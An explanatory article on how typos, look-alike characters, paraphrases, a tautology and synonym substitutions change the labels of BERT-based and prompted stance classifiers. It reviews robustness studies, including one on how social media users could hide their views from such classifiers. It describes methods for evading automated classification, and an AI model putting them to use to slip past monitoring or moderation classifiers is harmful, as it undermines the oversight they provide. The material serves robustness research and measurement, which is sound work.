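# How small text edits change the output of stance classifiers, and what this means for measuring opinion on contested topics

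## What does a stance classifier do, and what counts as a small edit?

A stance classifier is a program that labels the author of a text as for, against or neutral towards a target, such as a person, policy, organisation or claim. Its input is the text and, usually, the target's name. Researchers use classifiers to sort more posts than anyone could read, and often add up the labels to measure how opinion divides on a contested topic. However, the labels are less stable than this use suggests. In experiments, adding misspellings or phrases that don't change the author's position has made classifiers less accurate.

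Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a public competition held in 2016. As described in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) collected 4,870 English tweets, paired each with one of six targets, and asked at least eight people to label each pair. One pair, which *Stance Detection Benchmark* uses as its opening example, has the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern" and a tweet remarking that Cape Town no longer has days with lows of −2 and highs of 5 degrees. The correct label is "favor", meaning that the tweet's author agrees with the target. Yet the tweet never mentions the climate, and no word in it expresses approval. A reader has to supply the missing step, roughly that someone who remarks on vanished cold weather probably takes warming seriously. Many pairs need a step like this. About 65% of the tweets paired with "Legalization of Abortion" contain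 none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

The third label, "neither", combines two groups. The organisers asked annotators to separate authors who are visibly neutral ("Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses") from tweets that give no clue either way, but merged the two groups because fewer than 1% of the tweets were visibly neutral. This label therefore usually means that the text shows no position, and it is weak evidence about whether the author has one. Other datasets use two to four labels.

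Stance is also different from sentiment, the emotional tone of a text. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, give the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which is negative in tone but favourable to Clinton. They also report that 50% of the competition's tweets on climate change have a negative tone, while 59% support the target, so treating negative tone as opposition would badly misrepresent opinion on that topic.

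A stance label applies to a pair of text and target, so one text can have different stances toward different targets. The tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" supports Bush and, by implication, opposes Donald Trump. The label also depends on how the target is phrased. A tweet that defends the rights of pregnant women is for "legalization of abortion" and, as Mohammad and colleagues point out, against the "pro-life movement".

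### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Most stance classification today uses one of two kinds of system. One kind, the trained classifier, starts from a language model such as BERT, which has learned general patterns of English from large amounts of text. The model turns the input into a list of numbers, a final layer turns those numbers into one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Researchers adjust the model's weights on texts that people have labelled for stance, until the scores match the human labels as well as possible. Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021) did this in *P-Stance* with 21,574 tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders.

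A trained classifier normally takes both the text and the target as input, although Li and colleagues also tested simpler models that received only the tweet. The training data determines which labels the classifier can give. Li and colleagues dropped the label "none" because their annotators could not agree on when to use it, so a classifier trained on their data has to answer "favor" or "against" even for a tweet that shows neither.

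A prompted model is a large language model that receives the task as written instructions, with no training on stance labels. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, list its inputs as the text, the target, definitions of the labels, and sometimes worked examples or directions for reasoning. The researcher writes all of this except the text, and it varies a good deal. Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, compared seven prompting schemes. The simplest only names the task, another adds a definition of stance classification, and another describes the kind of statement the model is about to receive. A template in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) includes an instruction to consider subtext and "regional and cultural references". Two researchers who give the same tweet to the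 same model may therefore be using quite different prompts, and a test of small edits can change the instructions as well as the tweet.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. The template just quoted came from a project that also trained ChatGPT on labelled tweets. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, describes a further design, the entailment classifier. It takes the text plus a sentence, again worded by the researcher, such as "The author of this text supports Trump", and returns whether a reader of the text would infer that sentence. The model is trained on general inference problems, so it needs no stance labels.

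According to Burnham, political scientists use stance labels to measure support for candidates and social movements, and attitudes to public health measures. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, add misinformation detection and social media moderation. For example, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied Reddit users' views on building data centres. They collected posts by keyword, filtered them down to 798, and prompted the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.1 to label each one. The model labelled 31% of the posts as against, 12% as in favour and 57% as having no stance. As a check, two people labelled 300 of the posts by hand. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.656 between the model and each reviewer, and was 0.786 between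 the two reviewers.

Under one of the three labelling rules in that study's prompt, the model had to label news of a rejected data centre as "against". The rule is defensible, since people who share such news may well welcome it. But the researchers chose to count posts that only report a rejection as opposition, and a different rule could change the 31% figure. Separately, Koyama and colleagues concede that Reddit users do not represent the affected communities, so the posts may not reflect public opinion.

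### How researchers score a classifier

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts with the correct label. Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others, as is often the case with stance. In the competition's main test set, for example, 57% of the tweets were "against". Most studies therefore report macro F1, which gives each label equal weight. As an invented example, suppose a classifier has labelled 100 texts, of which 60 are actually against the target, 30 are neutral and 10 are for it.

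| Correct label | Labelled against | Labelled neutral | Labelled for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Neutral | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| For | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 30 | 5 | 100 |

Take the label "for". The classifier used it five times and was right four times, so its precision is 4/5 = 0.80. It found four of the ten texts that deserved the label, so its recall is 4/10 = 0.40. F1 combines the two:

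F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.53

The same calculation gives 0.86 for "against" and 0.80 for "neutral". Macro F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, 0.73, while accuracy is 0.82. Macro F1 is lower because of the ten favourable texts, which hardly affect accuracy but count for a third of macro F1. A program that labelled every text "against" would have an accuracy of 0.60 and a macro F1 of only 0.25.

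The official score of the 2016 competition averages F1 over "favor" and "against" only, which gives 0.70 in the invented table. This score is not comparable with a three-label average, but neutral texts still affect it, because every neutral text wrongly labelled "against" lowers the precision of that label. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best of the 19 competing systems scored 67.8, and a rule that gave every tweet the most common label for its target scored 65.2.

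### Edits that should change the label and edits that should not

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input, made to see whether the output changes. Some edits preserve the text's meaning and leave the correct stance label the same, while others change the meaning and the correct label with it. A classifier can therefore fail by changing its label after a meaning-preserving edit or by keeping the same label after a meaning-changing one.

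An invented target, a city's congestion charge, can illustrate both. The text "The congestion charge has made my street quieter and I hope it stays" has the label "for". If a typo changes the opening to "The congeston charge", no reader would change their mind about the author's stance, so a classifier that switches to "against" is too sensitive. In a second text, "I hope the council keeps the congestion charge", replacing "keeps" with "drops" reverses the author's stance, so a classifier that still returns "for" is not sensitive enough.

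*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where it should move the output in a known direction. Both compare two outputs with each other, so neither requires the correct label for the original text. This makes the tests easy to run, but a classifier can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a program that labels every text "against" would pass every invariance test, however many of its labels were incorrect.

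Meaning-changing edits guard against that. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items that would usually reverse the correct answer. One item asks whether pupils should wear school uniforms and gives the argument that uniforms emphasise socio-economic divisions. The label is "against". When the question becomes whether schools should ban uniforms, nearly the same argument is labelled "for". This edit changes the target, so a classifier that ignored the target would miss it.

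An edit can preserve meaning for one target, in the sense of leaving the stance unchanged, and change it for another, so nobody can classify an edit by looking at the words alone. If "Marco Rubio" replaces "Jeb Bush" in the tweet about the only sane candidate, the stance towards Trump is still "against", but the stance towards Bush changes from "for" to "against".

Even for a fixed target, an experimenter needs to measure whether an edit preserves stance. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 edits and reports how often a separate language model judged that the edited text meant the same as the original. Layout changes passed every time, while word-level edits, which include typos, dropped function words and synonyms, passed 74% of the time. The rate for stance could well be higher, because the texts were general prompts rather than opinions, and a synonym can slightly change a sentence's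 meaning without changing its author's position. But an experimenter who assumes that every edit preserves stance will count some correct label changes as classifier errors.

Comparing a model's overall accuracy before and after an edit can miss changes that an item-by-item comparison would show. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, Tran found that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but barely changed each model's overall accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

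Finally, edits differ in where they come from. Some imitate everyday noise, such as a doubled space, a typo, or a word split in two. Others come from a program that tries many substitutions on one text, checks the classifier's output, and keeps a version that produces an error. If this search succeeds on most texts, then a determined person could find an edit that causes an error in most texts. That matters where somebody has a motive to manipulate the labels, but it does not show how often the classifier mislabels ordinary posts. Tran's catalogue marks the edits that a real user could plausibly produce, and separates out those that insert hidden instructions, since these change the task itself.

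Papers use the term "adversarial attack" loosely. *Stance Detection Benchmark* uses it for three edits, although the term suggests a search and these edits follow fixed rules, applied to every test text without consulting any classifier. The first rule swaps two letters in one word and replaces a letter in another word with its neighbour on the keyboard. The second translates the text into German and back to paraphrase it. The third puts the tautology "false is not true and" in front of each sentence. People make typing errors much like those of the first rule, so a loss of accuracy under it has some bearing on ordinary posts. Hardly anyone would write the tautology, so the error rate it produces doesn't predict the error rate on real data. It is still useful for testing what a classifier responds to, because the phrase is always true and so cannot change the writer's position.

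## How much do small edits hurt classifiers trained on labelled examples?

The main evidence comes from *Stance Detection Benchmark*, the source of the three edits just described (the typing errors, the translation into German and back, and the tautology). Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2021) applied each edit to the test texts of ten stance datasets and compared the classifiers' scores before and after. Average macro F1 fell by between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the edit and the classifier. These averages include some much larger losses and a few gains, and part of the loss may come from edits that damaged the meaning of the text.

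### The experiment

The ten datasets hold about 161,000 labelled items, with 2,394 in the smallest and 75,385 in the largest. They include tweets, Reddit posts, posts from debating forums, news articles and claims from Wikipedia. One is the dataset from the 2016 competition. Some datasets have only the labels "for" and "against", while one that pairs headlines with news articles has "agree", "disagree", "discuss" and "unrelated".

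Schiller and colleagues tested two kinds of BERT classifier. They trained ten separate classifiers, one on each dataset, and a single joint model on all ten datasets together. The joint model had a separate final layer for each dataset because the labels differ. It learned from about 99,000 training items, whereas the separate classifier for the 2016 tweets learned from about 2,500.

Unlike the single-dataset classifiers, the joint model started from a version of BERT that other researchers had already trained on GLUE, a collection of general language-understanding tasks. A difference in robustness could therefore come from this earlier training or from training on several datasets at once, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Schiller and colleagues also trained models with only one of these two features, but they didn't test those models on the edited texts.

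The typing edit put two errors into the text and, where the dataset supplied a target, two more into the target. In one item, the target "School Day Should Be Extended" became "School Day Sohuld Be Ectended", and the text "So much easier for parents!" became "So much esaier for oarents!". The predicted label changed from "support" to "undermine". A reader can still work out the stance, but four of the ten words contain an error. In a real study, the target would normally be spelled correctly, since the researcher types it once and can check it. The test is therefore harsher on short texts than "two typing errors" suggests.

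The tautology went in front of each sentence because the classifiers read only the first 100 word pieces of an input, and a phrase at the end of a long text might have fallen outside that limit. In a long text, the added words also push a little of the original text past the limit, where the classifier can't read it.

### Average scores before and after

The table gives macro F1 averaged over the ten datasets and over five training runs, with the relative loss in brackets.

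| Test texts | Single-dataset classifiers | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Typing errors | 0.557 (−9.9%) | 0.577 (−13.9%) |
| Tautology | 0.591 (−4.3%) | 0.587 (−12.3%) |
| Paraphrase | 0.601 (−2.8%) | 0.638 (−4.7%) |

On unedited texts the joint model leads by about 0.05. Typing errors cut that lead to 0.02, and the tautology removes it altogether. Schiller and colleagues had expected the reverse, since the joint model had seen many more texts, including forum and social media posts in which typing errors are common. A researcher who picks a classifier by its score on clean test data would pick the joint model, and would get less benefit from it on messy text than the score suggests. (The gap in robustness narrowed when both kinds of classifier had less training data, which bears on the cause and belongs to the next section.)

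### Large differences between datasets

The appendix to the preprint of *Stance Detection Benchmark* breaks the averages down. These are the scores of the single-dataset classifiers:

| Dataset | Unedited | Typing errors | Tautology | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 competition (tweets) | 0.684 | 0.503 | 0.680 | 0.659 |
| Argument Reasoning Corpus (forum posts) | 0.648 | 0.477 | 0.646 | 0.604 |
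| PERSPECTRUM (debating websites) | 0.801 | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| Fake News Challenge (news articles) | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.723 | 0.702 |
| IBM claims (Wikipedia) | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| UKP arguments (web search) | 0.617 | 0.586 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Snopes (evidence about rumours) | 0.727 | 0.691 | 0.594 | 0.705 |
| SemEval-2019 (posts about rumours) | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
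| Stance Classification Dataset (forum posts) | 0.570 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.574 |
| Internet Argument Corpus (forum posts) | 0.317 | 0.349 | 0.306 | 0.348 |

The first three datasets account for about four fifths of the average loss under typing errors. The loss is largest on the 2016 tweets, where the classifier's score fell from 0.684 to 0.503. Random guessing would score 0.306 on these tweets, so the classifier lost nearly half of its lead over guessing. The jointly trained model fell by about as much on the same tweets, from 0.698 to 0.505.

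With the tautology, by contrast, about 90% of the average loss comes from two datasets, Snopes and SemEval-2019, which both concern rumours. The single-dataset classifier's score fell by only 0.004 on the 2016 tweets, but the joint model's score fell on all ten datasets.

Some scores rose after the edits. The rises on the Internet Argument Corpus mean very little, because the classifier scored 0.317 on the unedited text, below the 0.337 expected from random guessing. The rises on the Stance Classification Dataset are harder to dismiss, because the classifier there was clearly better than guessing. An edit can evidently correct some errors while causing others.

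### Why a small fall in score can hide many changed labels

Gains and losses can cancel out in the overall score, as in Tran's test on science questions. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gets 70 of 100 texts right. After an edit, 10 of the right answers become wrong and 8 of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%, but 18 labels have changed. The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes when it should not or fails to change when it should. If the edit preserved every author's stance, the flip rate is 18%.

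With three labels the gap can be even wider, because a text can move from one wrong label to another without changing accuracy. Macro F1 is more complicated than accuracy, but gains and losses offset each other in it too. Schiller and colleagues report scores but not flip rates, so we can't tell from the tables above how many labels changed.

In *Catch Me If You Can*, a study of how social media users could hide their views from stance classifiers, Dogan, Altun and colleagues (2022) did count changes in both directions. They tested BERT and Twitter-RoBERTa, a similar model that had learned from 58 million tweets, after training both on the 2016 competition data. Three of the researchers edited 82 tweets by hand, each writing three versions of every tweet, for a total of 738. The table shows how often a correct label became wrong, and how often a wrong label became correct, for six of their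 thirteen methods.

| Edit | Edited tweets | BERT: right to wrong | BERT: wrong to right | Twitter-RoBERTa: right to wrong | Twitter-RoBERTa: wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters ("w0men") | 126 | 33% | 2% | 23% | 7% |
| Scrambled letters ("smtih") | 90 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 3% |
| Spaces inside words ("pro bably") | 84 | 30% | 0% | 21% | 5% |
| Hashtags removed | 57 | 19% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
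| Synonyms ("kids" for "children") | 81 | 7% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Idioms | 27 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Take Twitter-RoBERTa and look-alike characters. Accuracy fell by 16 points (23 minus 7), but at least 30% of the labels changed.

These percentages don't estimate the error rate on ordinary posts. The researchers chose words that seemed important to the stance, and they developed their methods by looking for changes that fooled BERT. Part of the sample came from that development stage, which used only tweets that BERT labelled correctly. BERT labelled 85% of the 82 unedited tweets correctly, so there were few wrong labels for an edit to correct. In a sample with more errors, the numbers of labels changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right would probably be closer.

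Dogan and colleagues also had a program edit every tweet in the test set, starting with the words closest in meaning to the topic. With four altered words per tweet, look-alike characters lowered BERT's macro F1 by 28% on average, inserted spaces by 27% and scrambled letters by 23%. Twitter-RoBERTa's score fell by between 20% and 25%. Dogan and colleagues had expected Twitter-RoBERTa to cope better with typing errors because it learned from tweets, but they found no meaningful difference in this larger test. The losses are close to the 26% that Schiller and colleagues found on the same dataset with two typing errors in the tweet and two in the target.

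Some of the labels that changed after the tweets were edited by hand also changed to neutral, although none of the 82 original tweets was neutral. BERT labelled 6 of the originals (7%) and 114 of the 738 edited versions (15%) neutral. Twitter-RoBERTa labelled none of the originals neutral, but 99 of the edited versions (13%). In a count of opinion, such errors would record people with a clear view as neutral and lower the totals on both sides.

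### Potency and relative resilience

Schiller and colleagues adapted two measures from research on automated fact-checking to compare edits and classifiers. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues noted that many researchers ignored whether their edited texts were still valid. They therefore checked a sample of about 100 edited claims for each method and used the share that passed, called the correctness ratio, as a weight. To pass, a claim had to be grammatical, carry the right label and meet the requirements of the fact-checking task. Schiller and colleagues used the ratio more loosely, for the share of edited texts that kept their original meaning. They put it at 0.584 for typing errors, 1.0 for the tautology and 0.484 for the paraphrase.

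The first measure, potency, describes how damaging an edit is:

potency = correctness ratio × average over classifiers of (1 − score on the edited texts)

With typing errors, the two kinds of classifier score 0.567 on average, so potency is 0.584 × (1 − 0.567) = 0.25. Potency is 1.0 × 0.411 = 0.41 for the tautology and 0.484 × 0.380 = 0.18 for the paraphrase.

A low correctness ratio can greatly reduce a method's potency. In the fact-checking experiment, the method that replaced words with synonyms and then paraphrased the claim by translation caused the most errors, but it had the lowest potency because only 34% of its claims were correct.

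One drawback of potency is that it measures the distance from a perfect score, so it includes errors the classifiers made before any edits. Without the correctness ratio, the unedited stance texts would already have a potency of 0.356, so typing errors added only 0.077 of their 0.433. Thorne and colleagues included unedited claims as a baseline for this comparison, and these had higher potency than four of their five sets of edited claims.

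The second measure, resilience, describes a classifier. It is the average score under the edits, weighted by the correctness ratios, and comes to 0.584 for the single-dataset classifiers and 0.596 for the joint model. By this measure the joint model looks slightly more robust, but only because it started from a higher score. Schiller and colleagues therefore replaced the score with the loss in score:

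relative resilience = 1 − | sum of (correctness ratio × loss) / sum of correctness ratios |

The single-dataset classifiers lost 0.061 under typing errors, 0.027 under the tautology and 0.017 under the paraphrase. The weighted average loss is

(0.584 × 0.061 + 1.0 × 0.027 + 0.484 × 0.017) / (0.584 + 1.0 + 0.484) = 0.071 / 2.068 = 0.034

which gives a relative resilience of about 96.6%. For the joint model the losses, from unrounded scores, are 0.093, 0.082 and 0.032. Its relative resilience is about 92.7%. The joint model lost more under each of the three edits, so no choice of weights would reverse the order.

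The formula in the preprint differs from the one given here because a sign error makes it add the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other. As printed, it would give the single-dataset classifiers a relative resilience of about −20%. The percentages in the preprint fit the corrected formula, so only the printed equation is wrong.

The 96.6% figure is an average over ten datasets and three edits, so the loss of 0.18 on the 2016 tweets barely shows in it. Like an invariance test, it also can't reveal a classifier that keeps a label when the label should change. There is some evidence of that failure in sentiment classification. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) describes a trained model that often failed to reverse its label when a negation reversed the sentiment.

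Another problem is that the correctness ratio determines how much an edit counts towards the total but doesn't remove the damaged texts from that edit's score. If half of the paraphrases changed the author's meaning, those paraphrases would still be included in the paraphrase score. Scoring only the texts that passed the check would have been better, although with 25 checked texts per dataset the result would have been very imprecise.

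### Did the edits keep the meaning?

The main objection to this line of research is that some edits may have changed the stance the text expresses, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes the objection most forcefully. The researchers took four programs that search for word substitutions that make a classifier fail, and ran them against BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. Three of the programs succeeded on between 65% and 93% of the texts they attacked. The researchers then showed crowdworkers 100 substitutions from each program, with the surrounding words, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each change preserved the meaning. Even for the best program, only 24% of the substitutions had an average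 rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

A successful attack usually contains several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every substitution was valid. Suppose that 24% of substitutions are valid and that they are independent. Then a text with two substitutions has a 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words that each program changed, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

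That estimate depends on the independence assumption, since nobody rated the complete texts. The authors argue that the assumption probably makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence than each change alone. But their standard is stricter than a test of classification needs, because a substitution can alter a favourable review's meaning without making it unfavourable. The share of attacks that changed the correct label is therefore likely to be well below 96%.

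Hauser and colleagues also required one of the programs to choose words and sentences closer in meaning to the originals. Its success rate against BERT then fell from 89% to 8% on news and from 91% to 11% on reviews.

The 96% figure doesn't carry over to the stance experiment. A program that keeps whichever substitution produces an error will tend to keep the ones that distort the text, because these are the most likely to produce errors. The stance experiment applied fixed rules and didn't select edits this way, but fixed rules can also distort meaning, so each of the three edits needs its own check.

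#### The paraphrase

The paraphrase is the only edit that people checked for meaning. Schiller and a postdoctoral researcher from outside the project each compared 250 original texts with their paraphrases, 25 from each dataset. On average they judged 48.4% of the pairs equivalent, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.47). In the preprint, one author did the check alone and the figure was 63%, so the share depends on who is judging.

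The rules allowed a paraphrase to be ungrammatical or to misspell a name, but not to replace "Bill Clinton" with "Invoice Clinton". Every sentence had to be equivalent to the original, so one bad translation was enough to fail a whole article. Some failures were serious. For example, "She doesn't want to have to wear what everyone else is wearing" became "It does not want to carry what all others bear", and no reader could work out a view on school uniforms from that.

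In another failed example, the original claim was that school uniforms often don't cover the female body modestly enough to suit Muslims. The paraphrase was that uniforms are "not modest enough to adapt the female body to Muslims". This is nonsense, as explained in the annotators' guidelines, but it's still recognisably a complaint about uniforms. Paraphrases therefore probably kept the author's stance more than 48.4% of the time, though nobody measured how much more.

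The average loss under this edit was small, 0.017 and 0.032, and mistranslation must explain some of it. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that faithful rewording harms a trained classifier much on average. The results from Dogan and colleagues' hand-written edits are mostly consistent with this. Synonyms turned 7% of BERT's labels from right to wrong, compared with about a third for the stronger typing edits.

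However, a small average loss does not show that rewording is harmless. Tran notes that paraphrasing can also improve a model's accuracy, so the average could combine many gains and losses. Tran also observes that translation through a more distant language drifts further from the original, and German is fairly close to English.

#### The tautology

Schiller and colleagues assumed that adding the tautology never changed the meaning, and did not have people check. The edit comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether classifiers could tell if one sentence follows from another. Naik and colleagues reasoned that joining a statement to something that is always true leaves its truth value unchanged. They also asked people to label some of the edited pairs. These labels matched the original ones 91% of the time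 when "and true is true" was added once, and 85% of the time when it was added five times. They report no such figure for "false is not true".

The logical argument is weaker for stance than for inference. "So much easier for parents!" is an exclamation and has no obvious truth value to preserve. More importantly, readers infer stance from what an author seems to be doing, and a post about a rumour that begins "false is not true" could well look like a denial. The single-dataset classifiers lost most on Snopes and SemEval-2019, which are both about rumours, and there the word "false" is evidence that an author rejects the claim. This overlap may be a coincidence, but for nearly all of the single-dataset classifiers' loss, it is unclear whether the edit left the stance unchanged.

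The same doubt doesn't apply to the joint model. Its score also fell by 0.09 on both the Wikipedia claims and the debating websites, where the topic is a policy or an opinion and the tautology has no bearing on it. It's hard to see how the phrase could have changed anybody's stance there, so this is a fairly clear case of a classifier reacting to irrelevant words.

#### The typing errors

For typing errors, Schiller and colleagues used a readability formula in place of human judgement. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

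grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

They counted an edited text as incorrect if its grade was higher than the original's, and 58.4% of the texts passed. But swapping or replacing letters doesn't change the number of words or sentences, so only a change in the syllable count can change the grade. A typing error that adds one syllable to a ten-word text raises the grade by 1.18, and the text fails even if every reader recognises the word. Replacing "hate" with "gate" doesn't change the grade, so the text passes. The 58.4% is therefore a very poor measure of how many texts kept their meaning.

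The true ratio is probably much higher. The authors say that people cope easily with small typing errors, and their rule skipped words of fewer than four letters, which left "not" and "no" unchanged. With a ratio of 1.0 for typing errors, relative resilience would be 96.1% for the single-dataset classifiers and 92.3% for the joint model, so the comparison between them hardly depends on this ratio.

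Two researchers from Dogan and colleagues' study read 140 of the automatically edited tweets, 20 for each of seven methods. Swapping in look-alike characters lowered BERT's score by 28%, but they found every tweet with this edit readable and unchanged in meaning. Scrambling letters in four words made two of the five tweets unreadable, although it moved more letters per word than the single swap in the stance benchmark. Removing hashtags sometimes removed the point of the tweet, as when "#ecocide" was the only word that named the writer's complaint. The evidence is modest because the sample is small and the readers had designed the edits, but it does cover meaning, which the readability formula doesn't measure.

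If unreadable tweets explained the whole fall from 0.684 to 0.503 on the 2016 data, and the classifier guessed on those tweets but was unaffected on the rest, roughly half of the tweets would have had to become unreadable. Two small errors in a tweet and two in a familiar target such as "Hillary Clinton" could hardly do that, so most of the loss on this dataset must come from the classifier misclassifying tweets that people can still read.

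Schiller and colleagues put errors into every text, and Dogan and colleagues aimed theirs at the words closest to the topic. Real posts contain fewer errors, in less critical places. Neither experiment measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when people mistype at their usual rate.

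## Why does a small edit change the label?

Researchers have proposed four causes. Misspellings may break words into pieces that the classifier can't interpret. The classifier may rely on words that merely appear alongside a label in the training data, or it may ignore the target. More training data may make both problems worse. The four causes explain different errors, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

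### Misspelt words break into unfamiliar pieces

Before BERT processes a text, its tokenizer, a program called WordPiece, divides the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. BERT then looks up a list of numbers for each entry, which it learned from large amounts of text. Common words have their own entries. For any other word, WordPiece takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on to the end.

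In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. This split is harmless because both pieces are informative. But "natuee", a typo for "nature", becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", none of which relates to nature.

The same thing happened to the text about longer school days, "So much easier for parents!", whose predicted label changed from "support" to "undermine" after the typing edit. According to *Stance Detection Benchmark*, every word of the original is in BERT's vocabulary, but the two misspelt words are not:

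| Original word | Misspelt word | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| easier | esaier | esa, ##ier |
| parents | oarents | o, ##are, ##nts |

The ending "##ier" may still suggest a comparison, but the other pieces don't suggest parents or something becoming easier. The argument for a longer school day depends entirely on the words "parents" and "easier". Schiller and colleagues conclude that the pieces no longer have the meaning of the original words and that the model has not learned to handle them.

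This is a plausible reading of the example, but they didn't test it. The target also contained two misspellings, and nobody corrected the four words one at a time to see which had changed the label.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the pieces do more harm than a missing word would. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which misspellings hurt BERT-based models significantly more than adding or removing whole words did. If a misspelt word simply dropped out of the input, the damage should be about the same. The wrong pieces therefore probably mislead the model, if the experiment altered similar numbers of words in both ways.

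A cleaner test is to change only the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same architecture, starting weights and training corpus, but different tokenizers. They then tested the models on 40 easy multiple-choice items, such as completing "The capital of France is", and on versions that native speakers had edited. One model's tokenizer splits text into bytes, roughly one per letter in English, so a typo changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word the same.

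These are the relative losses in accuracy on the English items:

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar mistakes | Typos, scanning errors and similar noise |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT's (WordPiece) | 11% | 18% |
| ByT5's (bytes) | 4% | 14% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% |

Splitting explains only part of the loss. The model that reads bytes lost much less than the others on spelling and grammar mistakes, but it lost nearly as much as the average model on noise, which includes the kind of random typing error used in the stance experiments. Its loss on noise was only about a fifth smaller than WordPiece's. This makes sense, because a model that has seen "parents" many thousands of times and "oarents" almost never will have trouble with "oarents" however the tokenizer divides it.

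These models completed factual statements and were not trained on stance, so the proportions could be different for a stance classifier. With 40 questions, a difference of a few points is also uncertain. But the experiment suggests that Schiller and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, and that part of the damage comes from how WordPiece splits words and part from the rarity of the misspelt word.

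Neither of these explains why some typos matter far more than others. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports a test on sentiment classification, where BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. The researchers ranked the words in each text by gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in a word's numbers. They then put a single typo into each text:

| Position of the typo | Accuracy |
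|---|---|
| No typo | 92.9% |
| Least influential word | 91.7% |
| Random word | 86.1% |
| Most influential word | 69.0% |

A typo in any of these positions can split the word into unusual pieces. The effect on the label depends mostly on how much the classifier was relying on that word.

### Words that accompany a label without deciding it

A spurious cue is a word or other feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but doesn't determine the stance. The word "not" is the usual example. Suppose a training set has 500 texts against their targets and 500 in favour, and "not" appears in 140 of the texts against and 60 of those in favour. A classifier that labels every text containing "not" as "against" will be right on 70% of those 200 texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it will strengthen the connection between "not" and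 "against".

A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of opposition is likely to mislabel "I do not want the council to drop the congestion charge", which is in favour of the charge. It may also mislabel a favourable text when an experimenter puts "false is not true and" in front of it, which is how Schiller and colleagues explain the losses under this tautology edit.

#### The argument experiment

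The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from a related task. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a dataset in which each item has a claim, a reason, and two statements called warrants. The program has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

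BERT's best run got 77% of the test items right after training on only 1,210 items, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao found BERT's score suspicious because the task requires world knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as the fact that Google is a search engine.

They therefore looked for cues in the warrants and used two measures to describe them. The coverage of a word is the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains it. Its productivity is how often that warrant is the correct one. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not", and guessed on the remaining items, would score

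0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57

or 57%, which is well short of 77%. In the test items the productivity of "not" was just 52%, so the word alone was nearly useless there. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues such as "is", "do" and "are", and productive pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". Their argument is that BERT combined many of these.

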